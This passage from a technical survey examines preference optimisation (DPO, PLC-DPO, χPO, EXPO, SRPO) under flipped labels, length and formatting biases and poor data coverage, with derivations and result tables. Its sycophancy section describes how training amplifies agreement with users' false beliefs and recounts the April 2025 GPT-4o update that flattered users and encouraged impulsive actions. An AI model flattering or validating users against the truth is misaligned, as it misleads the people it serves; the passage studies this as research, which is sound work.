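| Flip rate | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate | PLC-DPO correction on flips | RW-DPO correction on flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
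| 0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 51% |

PLC-DPO chose which pairs to correct about as well as chance, yet its win rate did not fall. RW-DPO was better at picking out flipped pairs but found only about 30% of them, and its win rate was no higher overall. Finding flipped pairs therefore cannot explain most of the two methods' advantage over DPO. Both also beat DPO when no flips were added, and after one epoch the lead was larger, with win rates of about 49% compared with 38% for DPO.

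One possible explanation is that both methods amplify preferences the policy has already formed and so move it further from the reference in the same number of steps. After two epochs, both were less accurate than DPO on clean held-out pairs, which fits this explanation. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence from the reference would test it.

Cho and colleagues report better detection in one of their own tests. With 20% of pairs flipped, the average flip weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others, so flipped pairs received about 38% of the total flip weight. But when they flipped hard pairs instead, flipped pairs tended to get lower flip weights than unflipped ones at flip rates of 5% and 10%, and detection was no better than chance at 20%. Some of the unflipped pairs with high flip weights may already have been mislabelled in UltraFeedback. PLC-DPO's flip weights tended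 to be higher where a separate reward model disagreed with the original label, but that reward model also judged the main experiments, so agreeing with it could raise the win rate without making the labels more accurate.

### Self-confirmation

Using a policy's own preferences to judge which labels are correct can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the policy has wrongly learned to prefer a confident tone, and a correct label favours a cautious answer. At a margin of −2 with an assumed flip rate of 20%, the label's estimated chance of being right is 35%, so its influence shrinks. If training on other pairs pushes the margin to −4, the estimate falls to 7%, and a method that reverses suspect pairs will flip the correct label and train the policy to prefer confidence even more.

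Luo and colleagues point out that in RW-DPO, reversing every label and replacing every weight $w$ with $1-w$ leaves the fit unchanged. The likelihood alone therefore cannot rule out the reversed solution, so training must start from a policy that already ranks most pairs correctly. Luo and colleagues' guarantees require an initial fit that points in the right direction, and they note that a minority of flipped labels tied to a feature can break this condition.

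Correction usually follows a warm-up, in which the policy trains on all the labels with ordinary DPO. This works because networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual errors, as Xu and colleagues note when explaining FA-DPO's warm-up. If the warm-up is too long, the policy memorises the flipped labels and its margins no longer reveal them. By default, PLC-DPO warms up for 7% of training, then gradually strengthens the correction.

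The evidence for any particular warm-up length is weak. With Qwen2.5-7B on the original labels, PLC-DPO won 57.9% of comparisons with no warm-up, 58.3% with the default, 64.4% with a 15% warm-up and 59.1% with a 30% warm-up. With 20% of the pairs flipped, extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% raised the average from 71.0% to 73.6% but hardly changed how well the method detected the flips. The large loss in the ablation came from removing the warm-up and the confidence gate together, so the gate may account for most of it.

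A warm-up also does not protect against errors that most labellers share. The policy learns these errors during the warm-up, and the correction then weakens the labels from people who did not make them. A reward model trained on other data, or a second person, can check the labels independently of the policy.

### Hard pairs and minority views

Hard pairs with correct labels look much like pairs with flipped labels. If a policy cannot yet follow a proof, it may prefer the answer with the invalid step, and the correct label will have a high loss. Removing such pairs leaves the policy with the questions it already answers well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that ROPO might discard a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination because its responses are mislabelled. A filter that always removes 20% of pairs also does so when the dataset is clean.

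Minority preferences are at risk for the same reason. If labellers are split 70 to 30 between short and long answers, a policy that represents the split correctly has a margin of −0.85 for each minority label. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the formula gives such a label a 63% chance of being right, so it keeps some influence. A filter that ranks pairs by loss would remove the minority labels first. ROPO's bounded term suppresses minority preferences even more, because its optimum gives the majority's choice a probability of 1. Liang and colleagues keep part of the DPO loss partly to soften this. Suspect pairs are worth checking before removal, in case they come disproportionately from certain labellers, topics or languages.

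A developer can measure a method's precision before relying on it by flipping 5% of the labels in a trusted sample and calculating what fraction of the flagged pairs had been flipped. The sample should include hard pairs, because detection was worst on them. If precision is above one half and the pairs flagged by mistake show no pattern, reversing the labels of flagged pairs is reasonable. If precision is lower, reducing the weight of flagged pairs is safer, and a person should read some of them before any are dropped.

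## Dealing with labels that err in one direction

None of the methods above can correct a mistake that most annotators share. If annotators prefer longer answers regardless of quality, their labels agree, and collecting more of them only makes the preference look more certain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can also bias many annotators in the same direction.

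### The weight a reward model gives to length

Suppose that one unit of quality adds 1 to the log-odds of winning a comparison, and that every extra 100 words adds 0.5 although the words are worth nothing. *ABC-Align* (2026) builds its simulated biased labeller in the same way, by adding a fixed bias direction to the true reward weights. With unlimited labels, three kinds of pairs give these results:

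| First response compared with the second | True preference for the first | Labels favouring the first | Log-odds of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit better, same length | 73% | 73% | 1.0 |
| Equally good, 100 words longer | 50% | 62% | 0.5 |
| One unit better, 300 words shorter | 73% | 38% | −0.5 |

A reward model with one weight for quality and one for length can fit every row. The top row sets the quality weight at 1, and the middle row sets the length weight at 0.5 per 100 words. The bottom row then fits exactly, because $1 - 3 \times 0.5 = -0.5$. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but with the wrong rewards. Unlike random flips, which produce margins that no set of rewards can reproduce, this bias doesn't show up as a poor fit.

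Assuming a flip rate makes the bias worse. In the bottom row, 62% of labels favour the longer, worse response, and robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 20% raises that to 70%. Many other noise-robust methods also assume random flips because, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes, researchers know little about how annotation errors arise in practice.

A flip detector assigns the wrong labels a higher probability of being correct than the right ones. For a policy that has fitted the bottom row, the formula in the previous section gives each label that favours the worse response an 87% chance of being right, and each label that favours the better response a 71% chance.

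Training then magnifies the bias. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies a response's weight by $e^5$, about 148, for every extra 100 words. If two equally good responses differed by 100 words and were equally likely under the reference policy, the trained policy would favour the longer one 99.3% of the time, although labellers chose it only 62% of the time.

### Length and formatting

A small difference in length between chosen and rejected responses can make a model's answers much longer. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen responses are on average 5% longer than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 8% longer in TL;DR. After DPO on these datasets, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers, which is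 consistent with the calculation above.

The gap is wider in other datasets. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that winning responses were 20% longer on average when Chatbot Arena users voted, and 36% longer when GPT-4 judged responses on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The longer answers may have been better, so these gaps don't prove bias. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared responses that had a particular kind of formatting with the same responses after it was removed. GPT-4 Turbo preferred versions with bold text 89.5% of the time, emojis 87% and lists 76%, counting ties as half a win.

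People also tend to prefer lists. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several public reward models. When only one response used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. On rewritten pairs that differed mainly in structure, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges only about 15% of the time, so much of the models' preference for lists may reflect what people want. On pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time.

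A reward model can pick up a formatting bias from very few pairs. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples with lists from a dataset based on UltraFeedback, and a reward model trained on the rest preferred lists 51% of the time, close to chance. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it rose to 77.5%. So few pairs may have been enough because nothing in the filtered data contradicted them.

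Reward models then labelled responses sampled from Llama-3-8B, which was trained on the results with DPO. Llama-3-8B already used bold text and lists often, and DPO made it use both more, even when the labels came from the reward model trained on the filtered data.

The direction of a length bias depends on the task. On mathematical problems, the baseline reward models in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gave longer answers lower scores. A length penalty designed for chat would worsen this bias.

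### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training increases it. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy agrees with a user's false belief, and $\Delta$ the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. When the KL penalty is strong, the change in the probability of agreement is approximately

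$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

Agreement therefore rises if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. If the reference policy almost never agrees with a false belief, $p$ is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify. With a weaker KL penalty, the change depends on the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of the average reward, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average.

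The gap $\Delta$ is computed from pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. With unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, it equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. The gap can be negative even if most annotators prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if 60% prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% do in the tenth, the average is −0.09 and the reward model favours correction.

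To measure the gap in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a wrong guess from the user or the user's unjustified challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of $N$ responses increased sycophancy on those prompts as $N$ grew and reduced it on the others.

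Sycophantic labels could come from annotators who like a supportive tone or who share the user's mistake. If the cause is a shared mistake, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophantic rewards.

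OpenAI already trained on several reward signals. Its early assessment was that the update's combined changes weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main signal lowers an agreeable reply's score by 0.3 and user ratings, before weighting, raise it by 0.5. The total is −0.05 if the ratings have half the weight of the main signal, but +0.05 if they have 70% of it. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and did not isolate each change's effect.

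Offline evaluations before release, including those of behaviour, gave generally positive results, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive user signals. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so they were unlikely to reveal a bias in that feedback.

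Over the first weekend, OpenAI concluded from early usage and user feedback that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the harm and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter, earlier account, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback. The company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

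### AI judges and their own style

An AI judge may favour text that resembles its own. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking annotations made by people and models, lists this self-preference among the consistent influences on AI judges. Swapping the order of the responses does not reveal it, and other judges from the same model family may share it.

The evidence that AI judges' labels favour their own writing is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts favoured length, bold text and lists more strongly than human votes did, and also favoured emojis and links, which human votes did not. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose the more flattering of two responses about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These biases do not necessarily mean that a judge favours its own writing. Establishing that would require comparing the judge's responses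 with another model's on pairs that people rate as equal. The distinction matters less for training, because the policy learns whatever style the judge rewards. If the policy is also the judge, the effect can build up over several rounds, as a later section explains.

Asking labellers to score specific qualities may reduce the problem. The labels in UltraFeedback average GPT-4's separate scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker formatting bias in UltraFeedback than in datasets labelled with a single overall judgment.

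Human labels can also help calibrate a set of judges, but only if the labels are not consistently biased themselves. In simulations for *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), random errors in the human ratings did less damage to a learned combination of judges than consistent shifts did.

### Balanced and counterfactual pairs

The simplest remedy is to balance the data by deleting labels until the longer response wins as often as it loses. This works for equally good responses, as in the middle row of the worked example, where it lowers the longer response's share of wins from 62% to 50%. In the bottom row, balancing raises the shorter response's share from 38% to only 50%, but the true share is 73%. Balancing is correct only among pairs where quality and length are unrelated. If longer answers to a medical question are usually more complete, balancing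 removes a real preference along with the bias.

Deleting every pair that contains a suspect feature wastes even more data. Zhang and colleagues found that doing so weakened the reward model, which still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time.

Counterfactual pairs add information instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite rejected responses so that they were longer, vaguer or more flattering, for example, and paired each with the original chosen response. Fine-tuning reward models on these pairs reduced their average disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Most of the improvement came from two features:

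| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

The method overcorrected sycophancy and list structure, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. One reason may be that the added feature always appears in the rejected response, so training can push its weight below zero. Labelling a response and its padded version as a tie would instead push the weight towards zero. These figures rely on human judgments of only 100 pairs per feature, so the smaller changes are uncertain. The study did not test whether policies trained with the corrected reward models improved.

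To build counterfactual pairs, someone must name the feature in advance, and the rewriting model must change nothing else. For example, when the feature is length, if the longer version also introduces an error, the reward model learns about the error instead.

### A length penalty in DPO

Park and colleagues build the correction into the loss. They subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the KL-penalised objective, where $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives the same expression as in the derivation of DPO, plus $\alpha|y|$, and the loss becomes

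$$L = -\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The additional term accounts for the effect of length on the label, so the margin $m$ only has to account for the rest. In the worked example, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 per 100 words gives a margin of 1 in the top and bottom rows and 0 in the middle row, which are the true values. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, the margin in the middle row is −0.3, and the policy learns to prefer the shorter of two equally good answers.

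The labels alone do not determine the right $\alpha$. If 0.2 of the 0.5 reflects a real benefit to readers from longer answers, $\alpha$ should be 0.3, but the labels would be the same. The value also differs between datasets. When comparing length with quality, Park and colleagues tried 0.005 and 0.01 on HH-RLHF but 0.2 and 0.5 on TL;DR.

In their experiments, the penalty brought answer lengths much closer to the supervised model's. At the same $\beta$, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on HH-RLHF and fell slightly on TL;DR, and neither change was statistically significant. The penalty was more useful with a smaller $\beta$, where it produced answers as short as those of ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, but with win rates close to 20% higher on HH-RLHF and 15% higher on TL;DR. A high $\beta$ also limits length, but it restricts every other change to the policy.

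Length-normalised rewards address a different cause of long answers. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a gain of 0.02 in log-probability per token adds up to 2 for a response of 100 tokens and 6 for one of 300. Dividing by the number of tokens gives both the same reward. SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, does this with the policy's own log-probabilities and no reference policy. Normalisation needs no estimate of the bias, but it doesn't remove the bias from the labels. If annotators chose a response because it was longer, the loss still trains the policy to prefer it. Averaging also reduces each token's influence in a long response, so one wrong step in a long proof has less effect on the reward.

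### Correction inside the reward model

When a reward model labels the pairs, a developer can correct its scores for length before training the policy. The developer can subtract a fixed amount per character, or use regression to estimate how the score varies with length and subtract that trend.

A newer approach changes the network's internal activations. *SteerRM* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into more interpretable features. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, work with individual neurons:

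1. They run the reward model on 500 examples and record the activation of every neuron after the last token.
2. For each of five features (length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text), they find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with it, positively or negatively.
3. Whenever the model scores a response, they replace the activations of these neurons with their median values. Two responses that differ in length then have the same activations in the neurons most closely associated with length.

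The intervention needs no retraining and changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and under 0.1% in the larger FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues used the corrected models to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with its own responses. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, followed by the ordinary win rate:

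| Policy and reward model | No correction | Neuron intervention | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 37.5% / 47.5% | 41.9% / 50.1% | 44.5% / 40.2% |
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.8% / 49.7% | 39.5% / 51.2% | 44.0% / 46.9% |
| Gemma, GRM | 58.8% / 57.2% | 59.2% / 56.6% | 61.5% / 50.0% |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.3% / 58.6% | 57.8% / 60.5% | 61.0% / 54.6% |

The neuron intervention raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.4 to 4.4 points. Shinoda and colleagues say it avoids trade-offs, but for Gemma with GRM the ordinary win rate and the MT-Bench score both fell slightly. The length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate more than the intervention did in every case, but it lowered the ordinary win rate by 3 to 7 points. Part of that loss may reflect the judge's bias toward longer responses.

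It is unclear how much of the intervention's benefit comes from removing bias. With GRM, the share of pairs in which the chosen response was longer fell from 55% to 52%. With FsfairX it stayed at 63%, yet both policies improved. The length penalty reduced the share to 26% with GRM, so most chosen responses were now the shorter ones, which suggests the penalty was too strong.

The regression method can overcorrect too. On RM-Bench, it raised the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX from 50% to 80% on pairs where the more elaborately styled response is worse, but lowered it from 88% to 60% on pairs where that response is better. Overall accuracy did not change.

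The neuron method needs a list of features and examples in which those features are not simply signs of quality. A neuron that responds to length may also respond to completeness, and setting its activation to a fixed value removes both signals.

To counter sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that lowers the reward of responses that agree with a user's false belief. It changes the trained policy as little as possible while keeping agreement from rising above the reference policy's level. If all agreeing responses to a prompt have a reward of 0.3 and all correcting ones 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. The penalty cannot make the policy less sycophantic than the reference, and they have not trained a model with it. Using it also requires detecting agreement reliably and knowing which beliefs are false. If the detector mistook true beliefs for false ones, the penalty would train the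 model to contradict users who are right.

Before choosing how strong a correction to apply, a developer can ask careful judges to compare short and long versions of the same answers, separately for each kind of prompt. A factual question may need one sentence, while a proof or a set of repair instructions may be useless if a step is missing. After training, the developer needs to check each kind of prompt separately, because an average can hide answers that have become too short.

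## Training on responses another model wrote

A dataset can skew training even if every label is correct. All the losses in the previous sections average over the pairs in the data, so a frequent comparison counts for more than a rare one. How often each comparison occurs depends on the behaviour policy that wrote the responses.

### How correct labels can favour the wrong response

Choi and colleagues show this with three possible responses to a single prompt, here called A, B and C. The table gives the true probability that people prefer the response in each row to the one in each column:

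| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.01 | – | 0.25 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | – |

Such preferences could arise if A and B were the same joke, with a typo in B, and C were a different joke. Nearly everyone would prefer A to B. Tastes in jokes differ, but most people would prefer C to either A or B, so a model should favour C.

Suppose that one dataset contains all three responses equally often. In another, the behaviour policy wrote B 70% of the time and A and C 15% of the time each. The average win rate of each response against a random draw from the dataset, counting a response against itself as half a win, is:

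| Response | Equal sampling | B oversampled |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.597 | 0.813 |
| B | 0.253 | 0.389 |
| C | 0.650 | 0.705 |

When B is oversampled, A overtakes C even though nobody's preferences have changed. Most of A's comparisons are now with B, which it beats almost every time. Only about 10% of the comparisons between different responses now match A with C, down from a third.

IPO's optimum depends directly on these averages. For DPO, the link comes from the Bradley-Terry fit. Let $\mu_j$ be the frequency of response $j$ in the data, $p_{ij}$ the probability that $i$ beats $j$, and $r_i$ the fitted reward of response $i$. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives

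$$\sum_j \mu_j\, \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_j \mu_j\, p_{ij}$$

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict, and the right-hand side is the observed average win rate. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every response, so the response with the highest observed average win rate gets the highest reward. The response that DPO ranks highest therefore also changes from C to A.

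With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third, the optimal policies are:

| Method | Equal sampling (A, B, C) | B oversampled (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40, 0.07, 0.53 | 0.63, 0.06, 0.31 |
| IPO | 0.36, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.39, 0.26, 0.35 |

A smaller $\beta$ makes the error worse. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimum on the dataset with too many copies of B gives A 99.9% of the probability, although 70% of people prefer C to A.

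Choi and colleagues trained policies on 10,000 simulated pairs from each distribution. With both DPO and IPO, the policy's preferred response differed between the distributions, as predicted. Their paper also gives a formula for DPO's optimum that averages the log-odds of winning, but the formula holds only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In this example, it would favour A on both datasets, which contradicts their simulation.

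The preferences in the example are far from the Bradley-Terry model. A beats B by 4.60 in log-odds and C beats B by 1.10, so under the model A would beat C by 3.50, but C beats A by 0.85. No set of rewards fits all three comparisons, and the best compromise depends on how often each one occurs. If preferences did follow the model, DPO would fit them exactly, and its optimum would be the same for any behaviour policy that gives every response a nonzero probability. IPO's margins would still vary with the behaviour policy, but its ranking would not.

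PPO has the same weakness as DPO. A reward model trained on the pairs with too many copies of B gives A the highest score, and the new responses PPO samples don't change that score.

### Coverage

The three-response datasets at least contain every possible response. Real datasets contain a minute fraction of them, so the reward model or policy has to extrapolate to the rest. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, analyse when this extrapolation is safe. They assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset and measure how well those responses cover another policy $\pi$ with the coverage coefficient

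$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient is 1 if $\pi$ is the reference policy. If $\pi$ always gives the same response, the coefficient is 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference policy, so it is 2 for a response that makes up half the data and 1,000 for one that makes up a thousandth.

The coefficient limits how much worse a reward model can be on the policy's responses than on the data. Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on a response. Its average size over the policy's responses is the average of $|e(y)|$ over the reference's responses, each weighted by $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

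$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,|e(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e(y)^2}$$

If the typical error on the data is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.14 for a policy with a coverage coefficient of 2, but could reach 1.0 if the coefficient is 100. Huang and colleagues prove a similar bound for the difference between two rewards, which is what can be learned from preference data.

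Ideally, the number of pairs needed to match a good policy would be proportional to that policy's own coverage coefficient. According to theoretical work that Huang and colleagues cite, the number that PPO and DPO need depends instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Even if the data cover a good policy well, these methods may move towards a badly covered one whose reward they have overestimated.

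The problem is worse with a downloaded dataset, because the KL penalty then keeps the policy close to a model that didn't write the responses. In the earlier example of a small, informal model trained on a larger model's essays, the labels provide evidence about the reward of essays, but the penalty keeps the policy near informal replies, which nobody compared. Even a policy with zero KL divergence from the reference can then have very poor coverage. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues suggest, moves the reference towards the data, but it also teaches the small model to write essays.

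### Why both responses can become less likely

Poor coverage may explain why DPO often makes the chosen response less probable. Huang and colleagues cite three papers in which the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' gains in log-probability over the reference model.

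For example, the pair in the first section had reference log-probabilities of −52 for the chosen response and −44 for the rejected one. Suppose training lowers these to −58 and −70. The gains are −6 and −26, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 2. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, but the chosen response is now about 400 times less probable than it was under the reference. Other responses have gained the probability that these two lost, and they may be better or worse than either.

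Responses in a neural network share parameters, so an update on one pair doesn't always make the chosen response more probable, as it would if every response had its own adjustable score. Two essays by the same model share most of their style, so an update that makes one less likely tends to affect the other too.

Huang and colleagues construct an example in which the lost probability goes to a bad response. There are four possible responses to one prompt, and the learner must decide between two reward functions, which disagree only about the two rare responses. The dataset has ten pairs, and there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in any of them. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The table shows what DPO does in that case at $\beta = 0.1$:

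| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference probability | DPO probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Common and bad | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Every response in the data has become less probable, including the safe one that won its comparisons. The policy's average true reward has fallen from 0.30 to 0.03.

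A falling probability is a warning sign because it means the policy is moving towards text that no labeller has compared. It is not harmful in itself, since a good policy should write neither response in a pair if both are mediocre.

### Pessimistic methods

A pessimistic method discourages responses for which data is missing. The KL penalty does this only weakly, because it depends on the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which grows slowly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

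Huang and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which is proportional to $C^\pi - 1$ and so penalises poor coverage directly. With both penalties, the largest possible increase is a factor of roughly $1 + 1/\beta$, or 11 in the same example.

The resulting method is chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO). Its derivation follows the same steps as DPO's, but where DPO's implicit reward contains the logarithm of $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO's contains $z + \log z$. Writing $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gains of the chosen and rejected responses, the margin becomes

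$$m_{\chi} = \beta\,\big[\,e^{g_w} + g_w - e^{g_l} - g_l\,\big]$$

χPO has to keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce the probability of some responses to exactly zero, and their rewards can't then be recovered from the policy. It also clips the margin to twice the range of the rewards.

For the earlier pair with gains of +2 and −4, DPO's margin is 0.6 and χPO's is 1.34, so χPO needs a smaller change to fit the same label. The difference grows quickly with the gain, and a response with a gain of 5 has an implicit reward of 0.5 in DPO and 15.3 in χPO. A χPO policy therefore can't make an unseen response much more probable without giving it a very large implicit reward.

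In the four-response example, χPO with the same wrong reward function and the same $\beta$ gives the safe response a probability of 0.72 and the rare bad one 0.26, which raises the average true reward to 0.36. DPO would do nearly as well here with a larger $\beta$, reaching an average reward of 0.34 at $\beta = 0.6$. But Huang and colleagues construct a harder example in which DPO improves far more slowly than χPO as the dataset grows, even when each method uses its best $\beta$.

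They also prove that χPO's shortfall in reward compared with any other policy $\pi$ is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\,\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model can represent. The bound leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference policy wrote the responses, that the model can represent the optimal policy, and that implicit rewards are bounded. A developer also has to choose $\beta$ according to a coverage coefficient that is usually unknown.

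The guarantee is weaker than it looks for long responses. The logarithm of the coverage coefficient is at least the KL divergence from the reference, so a policy with a divergence of 10 has a coefficient of at least 22,000, and its bound is loose unless the dataset is very large. χPO's limit is also strict for long responses, because a factor of 11 allows a total log-probability gain of only 2.4 across perhaps hundreds of tokens. χPO may therefore need a much smaller $\beta$ than DPO to be useful.

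A simpler remedy is to add a supervised term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for keeping good responses probable. This directly counteracts the fall in the chosen response's probability. However, Huang and colleagues show that a version that uses responses from the reference policy also fails in their examples. Earlier guarantees for that version assumed that the model can represent any mixture of two policies it can represent, which is not true of language models.

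### How little the reference may constrain DPO

DPO's protection against drift is even weaker when each pair has a single label, as is usual. Every recorded preference is then unanimous, which is the case IPO was designed for. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the policy minimising the DPO loss in this case does not depend on the reference. In practice, the reference still matters because training starts from it and stops early.

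The same argument applies to methods that replace the KL penalty with another divergence, which would include χPO without its clipping. It doesn't apply to IPO, whose squared loss has a finite target.

Hu and colleagues propose explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), which compares the actual probabilities of the two responses instead of their gains. One version of the loss is

$$\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_w) + \pi_\theta(y_l)} - \Big[\lambda\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + 1 - \lambda\Big]\right)^2$$

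where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the reference. For the pair with reference log-probabilities of −52 and −44 and $\lambda = 0.2$, the target is 0.80. The loss is then lowest when the chosen response is four times as probable as the rejected one.

Another version of EXPO adds the average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference policy. These responses need no labels, so the method can also use prompts for which nobody has compared responses. The added term resembles the supervised term that Huang and colleagues criticise, although their proof concerns combining the supervised term with DPO.

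Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with the squared version of EXPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own. The length-controlled win rate was 20.3%, compared with 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. The ordinary win rate was 14.6%, the same as DPO's. The experiment did not vary who wrote the training responses, so it doesn't show whether EXPO works better than DPO or IPO on another model's data.

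### SRPO: training a policy to revise its answers

Choi and colleagues change the objective itself so that the behaviour policy no longer appears in its solution. Their method, self-improving robust preference optimisation (SRPO), trains two policies. A generator $\pi(y \mid x)$ answers the prompt, and a reviser $\pi_\dagger(y' \mid y, x)$ reads the prompt and an existing answer $y$ and writes a better one, $y'$. The objective is

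$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi_\dagger}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[P(y' \text{ beats } y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\dagger \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

where the generator writes $y$ and the reviser writes $y'$. The reviser tries to beat the generator's answer, and the generator tries to write answers that leave little room for improvement. Each pays a KL penalty for moving away from the reference.

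For a fixed answer $y$, the reviser's problem has the same form as the KL-penalised objective behind DPO, with the probability of winning as the reward. The solution is

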